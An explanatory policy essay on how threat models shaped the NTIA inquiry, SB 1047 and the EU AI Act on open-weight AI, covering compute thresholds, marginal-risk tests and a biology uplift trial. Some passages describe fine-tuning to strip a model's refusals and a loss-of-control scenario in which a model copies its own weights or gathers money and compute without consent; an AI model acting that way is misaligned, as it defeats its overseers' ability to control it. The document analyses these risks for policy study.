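# Unstated threat models in the policy disputes over open-weight AI (NTIA, SB 1047 and the EU AI Act)

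## The three disputes and what each had to decide

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama series is the best-known American example, and many of the strongest now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, run on computers the developer controls, and people can use them only through the developer's service. In 2023 and 2024, three governments had to decide how to treat developers who publish powerful models for download. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, ran a public inquiry for the President. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, and the governor had to sign or veto it. The European Union was finishing its AI Act and had to decide whether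 open-source developers should have the same duties as other developers.

People in these disputes had different dangers in mind. Some pictured an attacker using a downloaded model to build a weapon. Others feared an AI system that nobody could switch off, or a market in which a few companies own the technology. Each is a threat model, an account of who or what causes harm, by what steps, and what would stop it. Two people could agree about open release while holding threat models that had almost nothing in common.

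### Weights, access and fine-tuning

A language model turns input text into output text by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers, called its weights. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. The trained weights are a set of files, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

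Someone who uses a closed model never receives those files. They type into a website, or their software sends a request through an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program calls another). Machines that the developer controls run the model and return the answer. The developer can log the request, refuse it, close the account or replace the model with a new version. A downloaded model runs on hardware that the user owns or rents. In *AI Model Weights*, the background chapter of its final report, NTIA counted this as a benefit for hospitals and banks, which can keep confidential data away from the developer. The agency also noted a drawback, which is that the developer can no longer see what people do with the model or take it back.

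Between fully open and fully closed release, a developer can give the weights to vetted researchers only, release a model in stages, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though NTIA noted that such licences can be hard to enforce. Anyone can download openly published weights, but the biggest models need data-centre hardware to run. A developer can also publish the weights while withholding other parts of the work, such as the training data. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has a definition for AI that asks for information about this data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against that definition and found that none supplied the data recipe.

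Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour for a small fraction of what the original training cost. A firm might fine-tune a model on Taiwanese text so that it handles local usage better, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to remove its refusals. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, compares the scale of original training and fine-tuning. Leaked specifications, which the committee thought roughly right, put the original training of GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or up to about 200,000 tokens. The original training used 65 million times as much text. The gap can be much smaller in practice, because teaching a model a new skill can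 take far more text than starting to change its behaviour. Still, people who could never afford to train a large model can often afford to fine-tune one.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers needed a way to say which models counted as powerful, preferably before anyone had tested them. They settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is

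C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from about two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how the weights should change. On that rule, a model trained on 13 trillion tokens would need about 1.3 trillion weights to reach 10^26 operations.

SB 1047 took that number, 10^26, from the cutoff in President Biden's executive order on AI. The bill's final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), added the condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of such a model counted as a new model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The EU set its cutoff ten times lower, at 10^25. A model above it falls by default into the Act's category of "systemic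 risk", which covers large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training at this level cost tens of millions of euros.

The factor of ten mattered a good deal in practice. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of the compute in California's definition, or about the European threshold. So the EU was regulating models that companies were already selling, while as far as California's legislators knew, no existing model met their definition.

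The people who used compute to measure danger knew it was only a proxy. The same committee thought that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a catastrophe, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. NTIA asked the public whether the 10^26 cutoff would remain useful in the long term. Its own inquiry relied instead on the executive order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

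### What each government had to decide

NTIA's role was to advise, and it had no power to ban anything. Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public through NTIA, then report to the President on the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and recommend policy. In its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency asked many questions, including how soon an open model of similar performance appears after a closed one, whether 10,000 organisations or a million must have weights before they count as "widely available", and whether anyone can regain control of weights already released. In its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), the agency concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor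 ruled them out for the future, and it advised the government to keep watch.

California had to decide whether to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm before releasing them. SB 1047 applied to open and closed models alike, but it became a fight about open weights because some of its duties extended to copies and modified versions of a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The message does not mention open-source or open-weight models, though much of the public argument had been about them. Newsom did not oppose AI regulation in general. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) reported his statement that he had approved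 17 laws on generative AI in 30 days.

The EU's question was narrower than either of these. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared (European Commission, 2024). By late 2023, negotiators had to set the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, which other firms build products on, and decide whether open release should lighten those duties. The Act lightens them slightly by exempting providers of open-source models from two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 53*, official text as of July 2026).

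Restricting open models therefore meant something different in each place. In Washington, it could mean a federal limit on publishing weights. In Sacramento, it meant legal duties that a developer might be unable to meet after publication, and a ban on releasing any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In Brussels, the open-source exemption mostly covered paperwork.

The three processes also overlapped. *Final Approval and Publication of the AI Act* (Pingen, 2024) dates the EU Council's final vote to 21 May 2024, the same day California's Senate passed SB 1047. NTIA's report came out two days before the AI Act entered into force. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect twelve months after the Act entered into force, on the schedule the European Commission (2024) had announced that day.

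| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | European Commission |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | NTIA |
| December 2023 | The European Parliament and the Council reach a political deal on the AI Act | European Commission |
| 7 February 2024 | Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 | AGORA |
| 21 February 2024 | NTIA publishes its request for comment | NTIA |
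| 27 March 2024 | NTIA's deadline for comments | NTIA |
| 21 May 2024 | The EU Council gives the AI Act its final approval | Pingen |
| 21 May 2024 | California's Senate passes SB 1047 | European Audiovisual Observatory |
| 30 July 2024 | NTIA publishes its report | NTIA |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | European Commission |
| 28 August 2024 | California's Assembly passes SB 1047 | European Audiovisual Observatory |
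| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Newsom |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models begin to apply | European Commission |

### Who took part

NTIA (2024) announced in April 2024 that it had received 332 written comments, and it repeated that figure in its final report. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362 without explaining the difference.

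The Open Source Initiative's page lists comments from large developers (Meta, Google, Microsoft), smaller companies whose businesses depend on open models (Hugging Face, Stability AI), the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, trade associations, digital-rights groups and a team of academics from Stanford and Princeton. The list is not a reliable measure of the balance of opinion, because the organisation campaigns for open source and picked the comments it found compelling.

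SB 1047 drew different participants. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Assembly committee's list of supporters includes AI safety research groups such as Redwood Research and a large trade union, SEIU California. Business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, led the opposition. Some opponents, such as the Flasher Barricade Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, had no obvious stake in frontier AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it.

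A few organisations took part in both American disputes. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, commented to NTIA and backed SB 1047. BSA, a software industry association, urged NTIA not to restrict open models and opposed SB 1047 unless it was amended. In the EU, the formal parties were institutions, and the Parliament and the Council negotiated over the Commission's text.

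### Open-weight models in late 2026

NTIA had wanted to know how far open models trail closed ones, and there are now decent measurements. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a common index and the release of the open model's weights. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The real lag may be longer, since companies can have stronger models that they have not released.

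It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that it is narrowing. In Raschka's data, however, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release in summer 2024, while DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. That looks more like a lag that varies between two and six months. The lag seems to be longer for hacking skills than for general ability. Hedlin cites an estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, arrived at the upper end of that range.

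The policy question came back in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and American officials began to discuss curbs on open-weight models. Dozens of technology companies signed a letter against such curbs, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that his company had ever sought a ban, but called for mandatory safety tests on all models, open and closed, before release. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the government's voluntary review of advanced models would exclude open ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found no general ban in place by mid-October, but narrower measures such as limits on government procurement. In November,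 *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) was still asking what a ban would look like and whether any government could carry one out.

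## How to tell which threat model an argument relies on

People who write to a government agency about open-weight AI seldom spell out their threat model. They write that openness drives innovation, or that some models are too dangerous to publish, and leave the reader to work out what they expect to go wrong. A reader usually can, because the danger someone has in mind shapes the rest of the argument. Five questions help to find it:

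- Who or what causes the harm?
- What does the speaker compare the release with?
- What evidence would change the speaker's mind?
- What remedy does the speaker propose?
- Which facts does the speaker treat as irrelevant?

### How the tests work

A reader can first identify who or what the argument treats as the cause of harm. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues for holding back some of the most capable models. It focuses mostly on malicious people, such as someone who uses a model to help build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. It also describes a more speculative danger that requires no malicious user, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's computers or acquires money and computing power without anyone's consent. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, the digital-rights group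 Access Now urged NTIA to consider how AI is consolidating corporate power, which makes large technology companies the source of harm.

What a speaker compares an open-weight model with can reveal their threat model, even when they never name a danger. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, a study of the NTIA inquiry, Aaronson (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation of why it had kept some models closed. OpenAI said it had continued to study and reduce risks that it discovered after launch, often in ways that would have been impossible if it had published the weights. It was comparing a model under its developer's control with the same model outside it, so its concern was losing the ability to recall the model. Someone thinking about attackers would compare the model with whatever attackers can already use, such as a search engine or another downloadable model.

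Suppose a careful experiment finds that novices with a model get no further towards making a pathogen than novices with a search engine. That should reassure someone who worries about misuse. It should do much less to reassure the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, which told NTIA that developers cannot recall weights if someone later discovers a worrying capability or unlocks one with new techniques. The experiment measures only what people can get out of the model today. CNAS's concern would require a way to withdraw the weights, or safeguards that survive fine-tuning. When NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence of marginal risk (the risk a release adds to some baseline) to justify restrictions, it chose a standard of proof that suits measurable misuse better than flaws nobody has found yet.

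Remedies are often the most concrete part of a comment. Databricks, a data and AI company, told NTIA that rules should focus on consumer-facing and high-risk uses, and that whoever deploys the model should bear the duties. This remedy makes sense if the harm comes from a careless business, such as a bank that uses a model badly to judge loan applications, but it does little about a terrorist who downloads the weights and does not intend to comply.

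People's responses to proposed remedies also help to show why they favour release. Seger and colleagues suggest giving researchers and auditors special access to models whose weights stay private. Someone who wants openness only for outside scrutiny should at least be interested, but someone worried about concentrated power will probably reject the idea because the developer still decides who gets access.

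The considerations writers set aside can be just as informative. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, state in a footnote that they do not consider scenarios in which AI takes over, so evidence about such scenarios would not alter their analysis. Seger and colleagues treat a model's rank against other models as largely irrelevant, and urge caution with a dangerous model even if better ones exist, other things being equal. Rank matters a lot to someone worried about power, because a model far behind the best gives its users little leverage against the companies that own the best. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, list fifteen possible benefits of openness and point out that it may still matter for competition even where people challenge it on security.

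The tests classify individual arguments, and one person can make several. Seger and colleagues discuss misuse, irreversible release, runaway models, outside evaluation and control over AI in a single paper. People who share a concern can also misunderstand each other. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that researchers had implicitly analysed different parts of the problem, which helped to explain why the subject was so contentious. Applying the tests to laws takes extra care, because a clause may be a compromise between people with different threat models.

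### Five concerns and their verdicts

Misuse, loss of recall and loss of human control are dangers of publishing a model. Too little outside scrutiny and concentrated power are dangers of keeping it closed, so they count in favour of release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists oversight and the diffusion of power as separate benefits of open weights, though people often mention them together. More scrutiny wouldn't necessarily spread power, because a company could let every qualified auditor inspect its model and still dominate the market.

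The verdicts in the table are those of a person who holds one concern and no other. Most real participants weigh several.

| Concern | Premise | Baseline | Fitting remedy | Verdict on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse uplift | A malicious person can do more harm with the model than without it | What attackers can already use: search engines, closed models, earlier open models | Tests for dangerous abilities before release; better defences for likely targets | Withhold if the model adds much to what attackers have; otherwise release |
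| Loss of recall | Someone may find a serious flaw or ability after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw or patch the model | The same model on the developer's own servers | Staged release that starts with restricted access | Delay until the developer has had time to find problems |
| Loss of human control | A capable enough system may act against the intentions of the people responsible for it, with no malicious user | The same system where someone can monitor and stop it, or no such system at all | Good evidence that people can control the system before anyone deploys it | Withhold if the system might escape control; a closed launch may be unsafe too |
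| Outside scrutiny | Outsiders catch faults that the developer misses or prefers not to report | Whatever access the developer chooses to grant | Published weights, preferably with data and documentation, or guaranteed access for independent researchers | Release, or grant equivalent access |
| Power concentration | Whoever controls the best models gains too much economic or political power | A market in which a few companies or governments control them | Published weights; competition law; public computing resources | Release, unless it strengthens the power one fears |

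### One model, released early or late

Suppose a company has trained a model slightly weaker than the best closed one and wants to publish the weights. In one version, nobody has published the weights of a comparable model. In the other, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model three months ago.

A person worried about misuse has good reason to object to the early open-weight release. Attackers could already use a slightly better closed model, but only under its developer's supervision, so the release still adds to the risk. How much it adds depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work in practice.

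Once the rival's model is out, most of this objection disappears. What an attacker can do depends roughly on the best tool within reach. If the rival's model gives an attacker ability *a* and the new model gives ability *b*, the uplift from the new release is

max(*a*, *b*) − *a*

which is zero whenever *b* is no greater than *a*. This is a simplification, since the new model might be cheaper to run or better at one dangerous task. But normally the verdict changes from "withhold" to "release".

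OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 resembled the later version of the case. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical know-how relevant to biological threats. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The release therefore added very little to what the Chinese models already offered, although it gave away nearly all of the closed model's ability in this area without OpenAI being able to monitor its use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as the increase beyond the risk from "existing models or other technologies", which covers both comparisons and does not settle which one should count.

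When an argument relies on the fact that released weights can't be recalled, the effect of a rival's open release depends on why the developer might want to recall the model. If the worry is an ability that people discover later, the rival's model probably has it too and can't be withdrawn either, so holding back the new model gains little. If the worry is a defect in the new model itself, such as a hidden weakness that every product built on it would inherit, the rival's release doesn't reduce that risk, and a staged release still makes sense.

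Loss of human control differs from misuse because the risks from separate models can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that any widely used model of this strength has a 1% chance of escaping its operators' control. If two such models fail independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, almost double. If both would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance stays at 1%. Real models probably fall in between, since companies train them in similar ways. So a person who opposed the early release on these grounds should usually oppose the later one too. A person who thinks models of this strength cannot escape control has no such objection to either release.

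People who want outside scrutiny favour release whether or not a rival's open model is already available. The rival's model is enough for some general research, part of what Hugging Face (2024) had in mind when it told NTIA that researchers outside well-resourced companies depend on shared weights. But nobody can audit one company's model by examining another's. People worried about concentrated power also favour release in both cases, though less urgently when users already have an alternative.

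Only the verdict on misuse clearly reverses, so it seems useful to ask anyone in these disputes whether they would change their mind if an equally good model were already available to download.

### NTIA's questionnaire

The questions NTIA asked shaped the comments it got. Its request in the Federal Register (2024) had nine main questions and 43 sub-questions, and four of the five concerns are easy to find among them. On misuse, NTIA asked whether state or non-state actors could use open weights in new ways to create security risks (question 2d). On recall, it asked whether anyone could regain control of published weights, what the methods cost and how reliable they were (question 5d).

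NTIA asked about scrutiny in questions 3b and 5f. In 3b it asked how open weights could make AI safer and more trustworthy, and in 5f it asked which parts of a model people need to evaluate or red-team it (deliberately attack it to find its weaknesses). Questions 3a and 6b were about competition. NTIA also warned in its introduction that concentrating access in a few organisations could hold back innovation.

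None of NTIA's questions was about an AI system that evades control. The wording of question 5d comes closest, but it is about losing control of files that people have copied. NTIA also quoted the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but ended the quotation with an ellipsis just before a list of examples that includes evading human control. In question 7i, NTIA mentioned "responsible capability scaling policies" as a possible way to decide about release. Seger and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy of this kind covered models with low-level autonomous abilities, so a well-informed commenter could have used 7i to raise the subject. Commenters could also have raised it under question 2a, an open question about risks, or question 9, which asked what else NTIA should consider. The instructions also invited answers to questions that NTIA had not asked.

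NTIA used closed weights as the baseline for open ones in questions 2 and 3, and added other kinds of software and information resources in 2d(ii). It did not directly ask how a new open model compares with open models already in circulation. A commenter who kept closely to these questions would therefore have analysed the early release in the hypothetical case and might never have considered the later one.

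In question 2f of its request for comment, NTIA came close to asking explicitly for threat models. It asked which risks were the most severe, which were the most likely, and how they related to each other.

### Limits of the method

Aaronson removed duplicates and counted 326 distinct comments, slightly fewer than NTIA's own total. Individuals wrote 241 of them, 81 anonymously, and companies, research groups, nonprofits, trade associations and others wrote the remaining 85. The Open Source Initiative's page summarises 31 comments, mostly in two or three sentences each. Findings about the well-known organisations may not hold for everyone else who commented.

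The commenters were also not typical of the public. Aaronson found that most named commenters had a direct stake in the issue, and that most commenters supported open models. She also cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, in which 23% supported open-sourcing powerful models and 47% opposed it. The pollsters had told respondents that supporters wanted to keep AI's power from concentrating in a few hands, while opponents feared that bad actors would build biological weapons or spread propaganda. They thus gave respondents two threat models, and a different pair might have produced a different result.

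A commenter's failure to mention a threat is weak evidence that they weren't worried about it. NTIA told commenters that they need not answer every question, and Aaronson found that most people concentrated on one or two. The Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, wrote that it was mainly answering questions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. That list omits question 6, which includes an item on competition across the economy, yet the Open Source Initiative's summary shows that the institute was worried about power in the hands of a few companies. Someone who wrote nothing about loss of human control may have thought it impossible or off topic, or may have run out of time. Someone who did write about it did so unprompted, which is better evidence that the concern mattered to them.

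A stated concern may also hide a commercial interest. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that some observers noticed AI companies becoming secretive just as their models became economically useful. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz similarly warned NTIA about claims from AI companies that want to insulate themselves from competition, but the firm invests in technology companies and has interests of its own. Comments shaped by interests are normal in American rulemaking. *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of 42.3 million public comments, shows that commenters with different interests argue about different things.

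Someone with a stake in the outcome can still be right, so the five tests apply to an argument whatever the motive behind it. Consistency is one sign of sincerity. For example, a company that keeps its weights private for fear of misuse should accept strict checks against misuse of its closed service.

Coding every comment by threat model would deal with some of these problems, but nobody seems to have published such a study. Aaronson sorted the comments by type of author. Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* sorted them by position and found that almost all the organisations favouring bans or severe restrictions were AI safety nonprofits. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI, but they coded the evidence commenters cited, not the dangers they feared. They found that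 businesses supply less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, which makes it harder to tell what evidence would change a company's mind. They also excluded 10,452 short comments, about 80% of them from individuals.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) is the closest thing to a template. Its researchers built a shared codebook to record which risks an author treats as serious, neglected, overstated or misframed, and applied it to research papers. The same method would suit the NTIA comments, especially as NTIA asked people to note the number of each question they were answering.

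## Misuse and the test of marginal risk

People who wrote to NTIA disagreed about whether companies should publish powerful models, but many of them told the agency to decide by looking at marginal risk. This test suits worries about attackers especially well.

### A subtraction with several baselines

To find the marginal risk of a release, one subtracts:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk in the same world without it

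Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1.0% without language models, 1.2% if people can use only closed models, and 1.5% if they can also use today's open-weight models. A company then publishes a stronger open-weight model, and the chance rises to 1.6%.

| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Difference from 1.6% | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
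| Closed models and today's open-weight models | 1.5% | 0.1 points | The new release |
| Closed models only | 1.2% | 0.4 points | All open-weight models, including the new one |
| No language models | 1.0% | 0.6 points | All language models |

All of these differences are correct, but they measure different things. The company controls only the last 0.1 points. A legislature might have prevented 0.4 points by acting before the first open-weight release, but it no longer can, because nobody can recall the models already released. Someone who says the new model adds 0.6 points is attributing to it the combined effect of all language models so far.

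The benefit of holding a model back also depends on how soon a rival publishes an equally strong one. If a rival is going to do so in three months, the company that holds back avoids the extra risk for only a quarter of the year. If attacks are equally likely at any time of year, that lowers the year's risk by about 0.025 points.

### Six steps for judging a misuse risk

Kapoor and colleagues turned the subtraction into a procedure, which they based on threat modelling in computer security. One of their worked examples is the use of AI to make fake sexual images of real people:

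1. **Identify the threat.** The people responsible are mostly individuals and online groups, and their targets are public figures or people they know.
2. **Describe the existing risk without open models.** People faked such images long before, with photo-editing software and simpler AI tools. A single automated service produced more than 100,000.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Online platforms can take the images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across platforms.
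4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Open models made it much easier for non-experts to target a specific person, and there are several documented cases of harm.
5. **Ask how easily society can defend against the new risk.** Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them from spreading. Cracking down on models tailored to this purpose, and on the images themselves, is more realistic.
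6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here. They concluded the opposite about automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws. They were writing in early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. AI has since become much better at finding software flaws, so their conclusion needs new evidence.

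They also used the six steps to assess seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different danger, and judged six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk to society.

Kapoor and colleagues' definition of marginal risk covers only "intentional misuse". The procedure starts from a malicious person with certain resources, so it excludes accidents and systems that act against their operators' wishes. Anyone who adopts the test in this form therefore also adopts its threat model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the framework also cannot account for risks nobody has thought of, and that it is not a complete method for deciding about release because it cannot weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits.

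### NTIA's three conditions

The test in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is broader in one way and narrower in another. NTIA did not limit it to misuse, and applied it to benefits as well as risks. But a risk had to meet three conditions to count as marginal:

- It is greater for dual-use foundation models with open weights than for closed ones.
- It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, including search engines and AI models too small to meet the definition.
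- It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

NTIA explained that the condition about future models matters mostly for policies that restrict publishing weights, because those policies can do little about weights that are already public.

If a release has to exceed every baseline, only the smallest difference counts, which is 0.1 points in the example above. This makes a restriction fairly hard to justify. The conditions also exclude some serious harms. NTIA noted that people make fake sexual images with models that have far fewer than 10 billion parameters, too few to count as dual-use foundation models. So the harm for which Kapoor and colleagues had found the clearest marginal risk mostly fails NTIA's test. NTIA still discussed it, to show that restricting large models could miss important dangers.

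The condition about future models is hard to assess because researchers mostly study models that companies have already released. Their results can serve as a baseline, but they are weak evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model. An agency that waits for such evidence will probably conclude that it has too little, whether or not the next model is dangerous.

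### How commenters used the test

NTIA wrote that commenters generally agreed with a marginal-risk approach, and quoted 17 of them in an endnote. Rishi Bommasani and other researchers from Stanford and Princeton asked the agency to compare open models with closed ones and with existing technology such as search engines. Bommasani also co-led the writing of the six-step framework, but the definition NTIA quotes from the comment leaves out the words about intentional misuse. The endnote also quotes Meta, which proposed the same two baselines as the researchers, but not the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI that IBM and Meta launched in 2023.

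GitHub, which hosts software code, told NTIA that the available evidence of marginal risk did not support government restrictions. Databricks wrote that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh the marginal risks, so companies should be free to publish the weights of even frontier models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, added a comparison with smaller models that carry similar risks and would be much harder to control, a baseline most other commenters had left out.

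The test also appealed to people who were worried about particular models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cited Kapoor and colleagues with approval, and warned that less than a month after the release of Evo, an AI model for biology, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans.

The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group often sceptical of regulation, wanted a stricter standard and never used the phrase "marginal risk". In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Stout (2024) argued that regulators should act on tangible harms and demand solid evidence before intervening, and urged NTIA to assume that neither open nor closed development is inherently harmful.

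Unlike a marginal-risk estimate, Stout's standard mostly can't include an attack that has not happened yet. This is a serious weakness for rare catastrophes, since there may be no harm to observe until it is too late. Stout did accept that AI help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is an obvious subject for regulation, so the disagreement may be smaller in practice. One of Stout's examples fits closed models better than open ones. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, Google had every incentive to fix the problem, and it was able to switch off the feature because it ran the model on its own machines.

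### Why NTIA advised monitoring

NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the publication of weights, monitor open models and prepare to act, or accept and even promote openness. It recommended monitoring.

NTIA rejected a ban mainly because it thought models were changing too fast for anyone to conclude whether their marginal risks outweighed their benefits. A ban would also have cut off much of the research that could settle the question. And if other countries went on allowing release, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. NTIA also rejected a hands-off policy, because that would have made it harder for the government to understand the risks and respond to them.

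Under NTIA's plan, the government would collect evidence through research and audits, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Possible responses included restrictions on weights, controls on physical materials, and better defences for likely targets. NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

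The plan relied on closed models for early warning. NTIA expected open models to match their abilities within months or years, and called the delay the "policymaking runway". In comments to the agency, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the delay at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. In December 2026 the delay was about three months, which left a government very little time to notice a new danger, agree on a response and put it into effect.

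### What uplift experiments have found

NTIA's report stated that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks than they could find on the internet, a claim that has not held up well. The endnote to that statement cites no supporting study, only a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold. On the same page, NTIA wrote that the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines "remains unclear".

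Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which using a language model did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack. Even with perfect instructions, someone can still fail in the laboratory, because the work depends on practical skills that people usually learn from each other.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together approximate the work of producing a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet without AI (76 people) or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind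 and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the evidence in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data, and estimated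 that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

That interval includes both a modest hindrance and a more than twofold improvement. The trial was large for its kind, but so few people completed the core tasks that it could have detected only a very big effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. So the trial is good evidence that AI in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that AI made no difference.

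Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific sequences and materials, which helps explain why they didn't help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the study, people in the AI group came to think less of the models' help, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. A later model that made fewer mistakes could help more, and users with more practice at prompting could get better answers.

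In the table's terms, the trial compared AI with a world without language models, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of open weights. It is still relevant because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months and, without their safeguards, are similar to the models that Hong and colleagues tested. By early 2026, people could probably download a comparable model. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, and the trial can't show how much they would help.

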